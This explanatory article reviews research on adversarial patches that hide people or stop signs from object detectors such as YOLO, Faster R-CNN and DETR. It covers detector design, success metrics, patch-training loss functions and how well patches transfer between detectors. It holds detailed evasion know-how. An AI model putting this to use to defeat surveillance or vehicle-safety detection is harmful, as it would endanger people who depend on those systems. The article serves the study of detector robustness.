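# Whether one adversarial pattern can hide a class of object from different detectors

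## The question, the detectors and the patches

An object detector is a program that takes a photograph or video frame and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Surveillance systems use detectors to raise alarms, and cars and robots use them to avoid collisions. Current detectors are neural networks. Engineers train them by adjusting millions of numerical weights until their rectangles match the ones people drew on a large set of training photographs, rather than by writing rules for what a person looks like.

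An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area but unrestricted in colour, optimised to make a model err. The patches discussed here cover part of an object and are meant to make a detector miss it. A person might carry one on cardboard or wear it on a shirt. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported no evidence that such patterns exist. Eighteen months later, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) presented a pattern about 40 cm square that hid people from a popular detector, YOLOv2, when they held it in front of their bodies. Other groups had by then attacked detectors with altered stop signs, which share one shape and mostly one colour, whereas people vary in clothing, size, skin colour, pose and surroundings.

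Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven trained and tested their pattern on the same detector, YOLOv2. The open question is whether one pattern can hide a whole class of object, especially people, from detectors it wasn't trained on. This matters because someone who wants to avoid a camera seldom knows which detector it uses.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weak claim is that one pattern can lower the scores that several unseen detectors give to people. The middle claim is that one pattern can hide most people from most unseen detectors. The strong claim is that one pattern can hide most people from any detector, including those nobody has built yet.

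A few measurements are enough to support the weak claim, and many published experiments do support it, but the effect may be too small to hide anyone. If a pattern lowers a person's score from 0.9 to 0.6, a system that reports everything above 0.4 still reports that person. Testing the middle claim requires counting people instead of averaging scores, and using a set of detectors that resembles those in use. Published results on this claim vary widely. No number of tests can establish the strong claim, which would require an argument about something all detectors share. Refuting it for a given pattern is much easier, because it takes only one detector that still finds the people wearing the pattern.

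For many detectors, researchers with full access to the detector have found a pattern that defeats it. This is easily confused with the stronger and less well supported claim that one pattern defeats all detectors. Even if researchers could find such a pattern for every detector, each detector might require a different one.

### From image to boxes

YOLOv2, the network Redmon and Farhadi (2016) present in *YOLO9000*, detects objects in a fairly simple way. (YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once".) It passes an image of 416 by 416 pixels through a series of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. The network also reduces the resolution by a factor of 32, leaving a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise the image content in and around one square of 32 by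 32 pixels.

At every cell the network scores five candidate boxes of preset shape, which makes 845 for the whole image. A candidate box is one of the many possible object locations that a detector scores; papers also call it a "prior" or an "anchor". Redmon and Farhadi did not pick the five shapes by hand. They grouped the boxes that annotators had drawn by how well they overlapped and took the typical shape of each group, which gave them more tall, thin boxes than earlier hand-picked sets contained. For each candidate box the network then outputs

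- four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object,
- an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object,
- one score per class, which estimates what the object is, given that there is one.

The confidence is the objectness multiplied by the class score. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72 for "person".

Most candidate boxes lie on background and score close to zero. The software discards every box whose confidence falls below an adjustable threshold. Several boxes often remain on the same person, so a last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes all others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until it has kept or deleted every box.

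The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Two boxes 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, offset sideways by 10 pixels, share 40 × 150 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 60 × 150 = 9,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Testers also use IoU to judge whether a detection is correct, commonly requiring an IoU above 0.5 with the box an annotator drew. Redmon and Farhadi trained YOLOv2's objectness score to predict the IoU between the network's box and the true one.

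Later YOLO versions score many more candidate boxes. Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, counted 10,647 in YOLOv4, which uses three grids (13, 26 and 52 cells on a side) and three box shapes per cell. They found that usually only one or two cells have high confidence for a given object, and at most four do, with boxes that nearly coincide.

### Three families of detector

Not all detectors share YOLOv2's design, so a pattern trained on one detector may be used against another that works quite differently. Researchers commonly distinguish two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors.

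*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard two-stage design. Its first stage, the region proposal network, runs over the feature grid and scores nine candidate boxes at every position, in three sizes and three proportions. For an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the grid has about 60 by 40 positions, which gives roughly 20,000 candidate boxes. This stage scores only objectness and assigns no class. NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 boxes, and the best of them, up to 300 in the paper's main tests, go to a second network that classifies the content of each box and refines its edges. A patch can therefore lower the objectness of a person's boxes so that they never reach the second network, or disrupt the classification of those that do.

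One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, SSD and RetinaNet, skip the proposals and predict position, objectness and class in a single pass, which makes them fast. YOLO's design has changed considerably since YOLOv2. YOLOv8 dropped preset box shapes and predicts a box directly from each grid position. *YOLOv10* (2024) removed NMS. During training it adds a second set of outputs that may assign only one prediction to each object, so the finished detector produces no duplicates to remove. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, made this the default. Their detector returns at most 300 boxes per image without NMS. It keeps an optional dense output with 8,400 candidate boxes, which needs NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. Jocher and colleagues describe YOLO as the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry, so any claim about "most detectors"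 has to cover it.

Transformer detectors go back to DETR, the "detection transformer" introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020). DETR also starts with a convolutional network that turns the image into features. These then pass through a transformer, a type of network first developed for machine translation, in which the features at each position can draw on those at every other position. Instead of YOLOv2's candidate boxes, DETR has a fixed set of "object queries", which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query produces either one labelled box or "no object". During training, an algorithm matches every true object to exactly one query so that the total error is as low as possible, and all remaining queries should give "no object". A duplicate box therefore counts as a mistake, and the trained network needs neither preset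 boxes nor NMS.

DETR matched Faster R-CNN in overall accuracy but did better on large objects and worse on small ones. Carion and colleagues thought the gain on large objects likely came from the transformer's use of the whole image, including context, which is the image content outside an object's outline that a detector uses to find or label it. DETR's successors include Deformable DETR, which restricts attention to a few relevant positions and trains faster, and the real-time models RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR, which have narrowed the gap to convolutional detectors such as YOLO.

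### Counting the people a patch hides

Suppose ten people stand in front of a camera and the detector draws a correct box around each of them. Then all ten hold up the same patch. Six still get a correct box, and three get no box. The last person measures 50 by 150 pixels in the image, but the detector draws a box around only the legs, the lowest 50 by 50 pixels. The IoU of that box with the true box is 2,500 / 7,500 = 0.33, which is too low to count. Four people therefore lack a valid detection.

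The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects that lack a valid detection once the patch is applied, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. The survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, writes it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i$$

where N is the number of objects that the detector found correctly before the attack, and F_i is 1 if it still finds object i afterwards and 0 if it does not. The choice of N makes a difference. Had the detector already missed one of the four without any patch, N would be 9 and the ASR would be 1 − 6/9, or 33%, because a patch earns no credit for hiding somebody whom the detector had not found in the first place.

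Researchers also disagree about how to count cases like the box around the legs. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) counted a person with no box as a "success" and a person with a box covering less than half of them as a "partial success". By their rules the example has three successes, one partial success and six failures, so counting only the successes gives 30% instead of 40%.

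Any patch covers part of the body, and that alone can make a detector miss the person. Careful experiments therefore include a control patch of the same size, showing plain grey, a random pattern or an ordinary picture. If a grey card had left one of the ten people undetected, the adversarial pattern could account for only three of the four missed detections.

Papers on detectors mostly report average precision (AP), which does not depend on one chosen threshold. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of people who have a correct box. The tester ranks all boxes by confidence and plots precision against recall from the top of the list down; AP is the area under that curve. Before the patch, the ten boxes in the example are all correct and AP is 1, which many papers print as 100. Afterwards seven boxes remain, six correct ones and the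 one around the legs. If the box around the legs has the lowest confidence, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches its maximum of 0.6, so AP is 0.6. If it has the third-highest confidence, precision at the six correct boxes is 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. Each correct box adds a tenth to recall, so AP is a tenth of the sum of these precisions, about 0.52. (Some benchmarks smooth the curve first and get slightly different values.) These calculations assume that the detector gave no weaker boxes to the missing people. AP would count such boxes even below the operator's threshold, so it is an imperfect measure of hiding.

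### How a universal patch is trained

Thys and colleagues froze the weights of YOLOv2 and changed the pixels of the patch, whereas ordinary training changes the network's weights and leaves the photographs as they are.

The patch started as random colours, and the training photographs came from the Inria dataset, which mostly shows pedestrians at full length. YOLOv2 first located the people in each photograph. The program then pasted the current patch over the centre of every person, each time randomly rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way, changing its size, brightness and contrast, and adding noise, because a printed patch never looks exactly like the file on camera. YOLOv2 processed the altered photograph, and the program computed a loss from the detector's scores. The loss is a number that is high when the detector still finds people. The program worked backwards through the network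 to determine how a small change in each pixel of the patch would alter the loss, adjusted the pixels to lower it, and went on to the next photographs. Because YOLOv2 located the people, the method needs no annotated images.

The loss of Thys and colleagues has three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

L_obj is the highest objectness score the detector gives anywhere in the image. L_nps, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each patch pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, measures how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next. For each pixel, the program squares the differences in colour value from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds the squares and takes the square root. L_tv is the sum of these roots over the whole patch, so it is low for a smooth pattern and high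 for a speckled one. The constants α and β set how much the two side conditions, L_nps and L_tv, count. Thys and colleagues chose these constants by trial.

They compared three versions of L_obj, which lowered the objectness score, the score for the class "person", or the product of the two. On test photographs, at a confidence threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 still found 26.46% of the people with the objectness patch, 39.31% with the product patch and 77.58% with the class patch. With a control patch of random noise it found 87.14%. Without any patch the figure is 100% by construction, because the reference boxes came from YOLOv2 itself. The objectness patch therefore hid roughly 60 percentage points more of the people than random noise did, a difference that covering alone does not explain.

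Lowering the class score tends to move the box into another class without removing it. One patch trained on the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors whose training data contain no teddy bears. The objectness patch avoids that problem. It failed mainly when it was away from the centre of the person, where the program had always placed it during training. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed copy and judged that it worked "quite well", but they gave no counts for those trials, so the percentages describe only patches added to photographs by computer.

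Most later work follows the same scheme. Without the printing term, and in notation close to that of Wu and colleagues, it reads

$$\min_{P}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\big[\,\ell\big(S(R_\theta(I,P))\big)\,\big] + \gamma\, TV(P)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- P is the patch, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and the only thing that the optimisation may change.
- I is an image drawn at random from the training set.
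- θ stands for a random choice of transformation, such as a particular rotation and brightness.
- R_θ(I, P) is the image I after the program has transformed P according to θ and placed it on every person.
- S gives the detector's scores for that image, one for each candidate box.
- ℓ, the loss, turns this list of scores into one number.
- 𝔼 is the average over all images and transformations.
- TV(P) is the total variation of the patch, the smoothness penalty, and γ is the weight it receives.

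The goal is to find a reasonably smooth patch that minimizes the average "person" score over many images and random distortions.

Papers differ mainly in ℓ. Thys and colleagues took the largest score in the image. Wu and colleagues added up a contribution from every candidate box, with S_i for the score of box i:

$$\ell(S) = \sum_i \max(S_i + 1,\, 0)^2$$

Their scores are raw values that can be negative. A positive score means that the detector places a person in that box or, for a two-stage detector, any object. A box with a score of 2 contributes 9 to the sum, and a box with a score of 0 contributes 1. A box with a score of −1 or below is already well short of a detection and contributes nothing, so lowering its score further does not reduce the sum.

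Averaging over images makes the patch work on more than one person. Wu and colleagues trained on 10,000 photographs containing people from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and a pattern that exploited a peculiarity of a single photograph would hardly lower the average. The formula does not include other detectors. S belongs to the detector on which the patch is trained, so any success against another detector is a by-product of the optimisation.

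### Universal is not the same as transferable

A universal patch works on many images and many instances of a class. Transfer means that a patch trained on one detector, the source detector, also works on one not used in its training, the victim detector. Either can occur without the other. A pattern tailored to one photograph could mislead many detectors on that photograph but fail on others. The patch that Thys and colleagues made at KU Leuven worked on people who were not in its training images, so it was universal to a useful degree, but they conceded that their patches "do not transfer well" to very different designs such as Faster R-CNN. They suggested optimising against several designs at once, which later papers call ensemble training.

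The two properties sometimes occur together. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single, barely visible disturbance that makes a network mislabel most natural photographs it is added to, and found that such disturbances generalise very well across networks. But those networks were classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and the disturbance was not a patch confined to one object. The result makes a transferable universal patch more plausible but does not show that one exists for detectors.

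Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the victim's internal workings, especially its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access. Wei and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers who know the victim's structure but not its weights. The training scheme above needs the source detector's weights, so it is white-box towards the source. It becomes a black-box attack only when someone uses the finished patch on a different victim.

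Some black-box attacks don't rely on transfer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks. PatchBandit, the method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), works without the target detector's weights but uses the scores it returns. It suppressed detections strongly on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and substantially on YOLOS, a transformer detector. Because those scores guide the search, these results are not evidence that a pattern made without them would work.

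How much the victim detector differs from the source matters at least as much as whether it is labelled "black-box". Wu and colleagues, for instance, count a victim with the same design as the source but freshly trained weights as a black-box target, though it is much easier to attack than a detector from another family. *AdvSerial* (2026), which concerns pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure, tests a range of designs: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR.

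| Source detector | Victim detector | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| YOLO versions | Deformable DETR | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO versions | 74.10% to 74.67% |

The row for Faster R-CNN contradicts the middle claim, at least for these patches, because that detector still finds at least seven in ten people, although the top row alone might seem to support the claim. The direction of transfer also matters, since the patch trained on Deformable DETR worked better against YOLO than any patch trained on YOLO did against Deformable DETR.

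*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports better transfer between detector families. The patches reportedly transfer very well among YOLO versions, and also from YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN and back. Both papers may be right, because they used different patches, and a patch can transfer in the sense of the weak claim while the detector still draws boxes around most people. Neither paper tested a YOLO version newer than YOLOv9, so neither covers the one-stage detectors that run without NMS.

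## Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

By 2017 several groups had fooled classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, first with faint changes to digital images and then with printed pictures and stickers on road signs. Detectors seemed to resist the same attacks. In their survey, Wei and colleagues list three possible reasons: detectors acquire more robust knowledge because they must learn where an object is as well as what it is, they process an entire scene, and their networks are more complex and produce several kinds of prediction. Wu and colleagues point to the large number of candidate boxes, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* points to the boxes' inexact placement.

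### Many boxes on one object

According to Wu and colleagues, a detector usually produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap an object. If a patch suppresses the box with the highest confidence, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the next best one. To hide the object, the patch must push every overlapping box below the confidence threshold, whereas an attack on a classifier has only one output to change.

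How much this matters depends on whether the boxes fail separately or together. Suppose 200 boxes overlap a person, and a patch suppresses each of them with probability 0.99. If the boxes fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The patch beats any single box almost every time and still rarely hides the person. If instead one shared cause makes all the boxes fail or none, the chance is 99%. Between these extremes, the boxes might form k groups, with the boxes in a group always failing together and the groups failing independently. With p for the probability of suppressing one group,

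$$P(\text{hidden}) = p^{k}$$

For p = 0.99 and ten groups, the patch hides the person about 90% of the time. For a weaker patch with p = 0.9, the same redundancy lowers this to 35%.

Real detectors lie between the extremes because their boxes share much but not all of the computation. YOLOv2 computes the five boxes at a cell from the same features, and neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the image, so a patch that distorts those features lowers many scores at once. Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's objectness scores and found that they dropped across the places where people wore the patch. But a box centred on the head or feet depends more on parts of the body that the patch doesn't cover, and detectors with several grids compute large and small boxes from partly different features.

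An early experiment shows both effects. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) altered whole photographs very slightly, computing a separate alteration for each, to make Faster R-CNN mislabel the objects. When they attacked only the 300 or so boxes per image that the network's first stage normally passes on, the altered photograph could produce a different set of boxes, which the network still labelled correctly. So they raised the IoU limit of NMS from 0.7 to 0.9, which left about 3,000 boxes, and attacked all those that covered an object. Most possible boxes then lay within a few pixels of an attacked one, and the errors spread to them. On one version of Faster R-CNN, the AP averaged over all classes fell from 69.14 to 5.92. When the rows and columns of the same alterations were shuffled, it fell only to 68.68. Boxes evidently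 fail together with their close neighbours, so an attack can succeed if it covers the range of boxes densely enough.

An attack doesn't have to address all the boxes at once. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked a version of YOLOv2 with 19 by 19 cells and five boxes per cell, 1,805 in total. Their loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any of these boxes. When the top box's probability falls below another's, the next steps of the optimisation lower that other box's probability. The replacement of one box by the next, which Wu and colleagues argue is the obstacle, therefore also happens during training, where the optimisation can respond to it.

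An attack also doesn't have to suppress every box that overlaps the object. NMS can't turn a box that was already below the confidence threshold into a detection, and Limberg and colleagues found that in YOLOv4 at most four cells have high confidence for one object. If four boxes were independent and each was suppressed with probability 0.99, all four would be suppressed 96% of the time.

Some recent results fit poorly with the idea that redundant boxes are the main protection. PatchBandit, the search method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, suppressed 89.7% of its targets on Faster R-CNN, 77.5% on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on YOLOS. Faster R-CNN was the easiest to fool even though it scores thousands of candidate boxes and relies on NMS. YOLOS was the hardest, and like DETR it needs no NMS. Three detectors are too few to rank the causes, and they differ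 in many ways besides their boxes.

### Boxes in slightly the wrong place

Detectors rarely place a box exactly around an object. In the October 2017 paper, Jiajun Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois noted that YOLO had an average precision of 78.6% when an IoU of 0.5 was enough, and that even strong detectors' scores fall fast when a closer fit is required. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the right still has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct, but any pattern on the object is shifted by that fifth within the box. In Faster R-CNN, the second stage receives the content of the box rescaled to a fixed size. The pattern must therefore work under many shifts and changes of scale, which Lu and colleagues thought might well destroy it. They considered the imprecision of boxes a fundamental problem, because more exact boxes require searching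 more candidates, which produces more false alarms.

One-stage detectors such as YOLO have no separate step that crops and labels a box, but their grid creates a similar problem. A sign that moves 16 pixels in the image moves half a cell in YOLOv2, and different cells may become responsible for detecting it.

Classifiers avoid most of the variation in distance and viewing angle that detectors face. The road-sign classifiers that researchers had fooled by the time Lu and colleagues wrote their paper took images of 32 by 32 pixels, cropped to the sign and resized. Lu and colleagues inferred that the cropping was close, which would have removed most of that variation before the image reached the classifier. They also suspected that such small images make an attack easier, because fewer pixels have to change. In the version of the YOLO detector they described, each prediction used at least 64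 by 64 pixels.

Lu and colleagues also raised a more theoretical doubt. A network that does well on test photographs must mislabel only a small part of all realistic images. For a pattern to work from every side and distance, its images across two viewing angles and a range of scales must all fall into that small part. They saw no clear reason why the network's mistakes would line up with the camera's position in this way. The network might have learned to treat different views of an object alike, and so to make the same mistakes on all of them, but they wanted compelling evidence before believing this. They preferred the simpler explanation that close cropping had removed the differences between views.

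In later experiments, the first patterns that Eykholt and colleagues made for YOLOv2 failed as soon as the sign moved from its original position in the image. They then placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the optimisation, and the resulting patterns worked in several positions. Thys and colleagues averaged over random transformations in the same way to make their patch. Researchers call this method Expectation over Transformation, and *AdROD* (2026), a paper on robust detectors for cars, lists scale and placement among the shifts it usually covers. A pattern that fools a network from one camera position need not fool it from others, but the optimisation only has to find one that does.

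An adversarial pattern works only under the kinds of variation it was trained on. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) trained adversarial stop signs against Faster R-CNN with random rotations, shifts and scales, but did not simulate the distortion of a flat sign viewed from the side. Faster R-CNN recognised all three of the strongest designs as stop signs from 5 feet away at an angle of 60 degrees, with confidences between 0.70 and 0.93.

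### Locating, labelling and the rest of the scene

A detector both locates and classifies an object. An attack meant to hide the object usually doesn't need to obscure both its location and its class, although *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) concludes that it must. YOLOv2 multiplies objectness by class score, so lowering either one is enough. Thys and colleagues hid more people by lowering objectness alone than by lowering the product.

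The argument that a detector is harder to fool is much stronger when the attacker wants a particular false detection, because the box has to survive and carry the chosen label. A patch that hides people doesn't have to produce a chosen label. Chen and colleagues photographed one stop sign meant to be detected as a person and another meant to be detected as a sports ball, each from 15 combinations of distance and angle. In 93% of the photographs of each sign, Faster R-CNN did not apply the label "stop sign". It labelled the first sign "person" in 87% of the photographs, but labelled the second "sports ball" in only 40%, often labelling it "cake" instead.

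Wei and colleagues give no measurement to support the claim that detectors acquire more robust knowledge by learning locations. Some of the apparent robustness may come from testing detectors with patterns made for classifiers.

A YOLO cell treats pixels inside and outside the box it predicts alike, so surroundings such as a road or a pole can help it recognise a sign that carries a misleading pattern. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that this context made their first patterns fail when the sign moved, but they did not separate its effect from that of the sign's position. Dependence on the surroundings can also help an attacker. Cai and colleagues point out that other researchers have fooled detectors with patches that don't touch the object.

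### The stop signs of 2017

These arguments developed during a dispute about stop signs, which began in July 2017 with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether known methods for altering images still worked from a moving car. They photographed real stop signs and computed alterations to fool YOLO. The alterations worked well in the digital photographs. YOLO found 30% of the original signs, many of which were far away, and between 0% and 8% of the altered ones, depending on the method.

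Next, Lu and colleagues computed alterations for close-cropped pictures of 100 of the signs, printed plain and altered versions on A4 paper, and photographed the prints. From half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the plain signs and 29% of those altered with the most effective of three methods. From one and a half metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration no longer worked. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a narrow range of distances. But they had computed each alteration from a single picture at a single scale, so the experiment did not test patterns designed to work at different distances. They also asked whether one could construct patterns that work under most viewing conditions.

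Meanwhile a group that included Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt had produced stop signs that fooled classifiers from many angles and distances. Some were completely covered by a printed poster, and others had only a few stickers. In October Lu and colleagues ran standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the group's photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones, and at higher resolution Faster R-CNN also found small, distant signs. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates, and they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

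They wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that can fool a detector, but did not claim that detectors were necessarily immune. They also gave "quite good reasons" why such patterns might not exist, chiefly the shifting boxes. But the signs they tested came from an attack on classifiers and had not been optimised against YOLO, Faster R-CNN or any other detector. The test showed that a pattern that fools a classifier won't necessarily fool a detector, but it could reveal little about patterns made for detectors.

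A similar test in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still gave a similar result. Patches carried over from image classification lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN only from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding image noise lowered it to 20.89, but the comparison includes no figure for noise alone, so it is unclear how much the patches contributed to that drop.

Two months after the October paper, three of its four authors built signs that did fool a detector. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each video. They used 12 videos to compute a pattern, 5 to decide when to stop changing it and 5 to test it. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame so that a program could paint the same pattern onto it at the correct angle, size and brightness. The program then changed the pattern in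 very small steps, often thousands, to lower Faster R-CNN's stop-sign scores across all the training frames. Lowering the mean score of the boxes on a sign worked slightly better than lowering only the highest score.

Tiny changes were enough to fool the detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked across different views needed large, obvious ones. Faster R-CNN found the original sign in all 110 frames, but found it in only 1 frame with one pattern and 10 with another. With a third, more extreme pattern, it found the sign in 1 of 40 frames. The patterns were added digitally in these tests, and they worked less well on YOLO than the paper's summary suggests. With the first two patterns, YOLO still found the sign in 158 of 220 frames, including 41 of the 90 with trees behind the sign and 117 of the 130 with sky behind it.

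The paper also describes printing the three patterns, fixing them to real signs and driving past. The following counts are the frames in which the detectors found a stop sign, added up by background.

| Printed pattern | Background | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Plain sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two less extreme | Trees | 84 of 160 (53%) | 114 of 118 (97%) | 116 of 160 (73%) |
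| Two less extreme | Sky | 122 of 226 (54%) | 72 of 228 (32%) | 167 of 226 (74%) |
| Most extreme | Trees | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) | 21 of 77 (27%) |
| Most extreme | Sky | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) | 84 of 132 (64%) |

The plain signs were 20 inches wide and the altered ones 30. The smaller plain signs were harder to detect, which makes the patterns look less effective than they were. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN missed most of the distant plain signs too, so a missed altered sign is weak evidence that the pattern worked. The clearest success was the extreme pattern in front of trees, but Chen and colleagues objected that this sign contrasted so poorly with its background that even people would struggle to see it. Lu and colleagues had themselves raised low contrast as a possible cause of the missed detections. The evidence in the December paper is therefore strong for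 digital patterns and weaker for printed signs.

It also reports that a pattern confined to one region of the object, as a patch is, fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally on stop signs and never on faces. In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), who had made the original classifier attack, replied with such a pattern. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, they optimised two rectangular stickers against YOLOv2. In their video, YOLOv2 found the sign only when the camera was close to it, and Faster R-CNN, which was not used to optimise the stickers, missed it in many frames.

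The note contains no counts, but the longer paper by Eykholt and colleagues from the following year does. The stickers kept YOLOv2 from finding the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors, and a poster over the whole sign did so in 85.6% and 72.5%. With Faster R-CNN, the stickers hid the sign in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors, and the poster in 85.9% and 40.2%. The results include no rate for an unaltered sign, and the Faster R-CNN program they used reported only detections with at least 80% confidence, so a sign detected with 75% confidence counted as hidden.

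In April 2018, Chen and colleagues added the missing control by setting a real stop sign next to each altered, printed one in a car park. They drove towards each pair from about 200 feet away and counted any detection with a confidence of at least 30%. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It recognised one altered sign in 1 of 405 frames, and the other two in none of their 445 and 367 frames. The test showed that a printed pattern can fool a modern detector.

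### Difficulty and impossibility

Detectors proved harder to attack, as expected from the arguments about candidate boxes and shifted boxes. An attacker has to lower the scores of many boxes at once, train the attack on varied positions and sizes, and usually make large visible changes. Lu, Sibai and Fabry needed such changes, and took this as a sign that box prediction acts as "a form of natural defense". The need for visible changes is only a small obstacle for an adversarial patch, because a patch doesn't have to look like the object underneath.

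Neither argument sets a limit on what a pattern can do. Showing that hiding an object is impossible would require a proof that no pattern of a given size can lower all the relevant scores over a realistic range of views. No one in the dispute attempted such a proof, and the 2018 signs refute the general claim for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. The failure of patterns optimised for classifiers or for one picture encouraged the belief that hiding is impossible, but it is weak evidence about patterns optimised for a detector over many views. The fact that a detector must locate and label objects doesn't show that merely hiding one is difficult, and the detector's use of the whole scene can help or hinder the attacker.

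Stop signs are an easy case, though, because they are flat and a poster can cover the whole sign. A patch on a person's chest leaves the face, hands and legs visible. A year after the drive-by tests, Thys and colleagues showed that a patch covering only part of the body can still hide a person, though only from the detector used to train it.

Designs that fooled one detector did not reliably fool others. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the 15 indoor photographs of each strong design. Faster R-CNN had never recognised one of these designs as a stop sign in the car park, and had usually not detected it at all. Six of the seven other detectors found a stop sign in every photograph of that design, and the seventh found one in 12. The design meant to pass for a person did better, with a stop sign detected in between 1 and 15 photographs, depending on the detector. Redundant boxes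 may be part of the reason, because a pattern tuned to one detector's features probably suppresses each of another detector's boxes less reliably. In the calculation with ten groups, lowering the chance of suppressing each group from 0.99 to 0.9 cut the success rate from 90% to 35%.

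## Digital tests of patches on detectors they were not trained on

The stop-sign trials showed that a pattern made for one detector can fail on another, but they included too few designs to show how often. To measure this, researchers train a separate patch on each of several detectors, paste each patch onto the people in the same test photographs, and run every detector on every altered set. The results form a table with one row per patch and one column per detector tested. Cells where a patch is tested on the detector it was trained on give white-box results, and all other cells measure transfer.

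Digital tests paste the patch into an image by computer, so they leave out the effects of printing, folds in a shirt and the camera. Wu and colleagues found that patches became less effective once they were printed, so digital results are closer to a best case for the attacker. But a computer can put the same patch in the same place on thousands of people, which no trial with printed cards can match.

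These tables also need rows for control patches. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, went further and built the control into the success rate itself:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{A_i}{W_i}\right)$$

Here N is the number of photographs, A_i is the number of objects the detector finds in photograph i with the adversarial patch, and W_i is the number it finds with a plain white patch of the same size in the same place. Suppose a detector finds ten objects in a photograph with no patch, eight with the white patch and two with the adversarial one. The photograph then scores 1 − 2/8, or 75%, which excludes the two objects that the white patch would have hidden anyway. Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked only YOLOv3 with patches trained on YOLOv3, so they did not test transfer, but transfer tests need the same correction just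 as much.

### Covering and pattern

Wu and colleagues produced the first systematic table of how patches transfer between detectors. They used YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, all trained on COCO photographs. One version, R50-C4, proposes boxes from features at a single resolution, and the other, R50-FPN, uses features at several resolutions. The figures below are average precision (AP) for the class "person", so a lower number means a more effective patch.

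| Patch on the people | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Random colours | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Detail of a Seurat painting | 47.9 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 62.6 |
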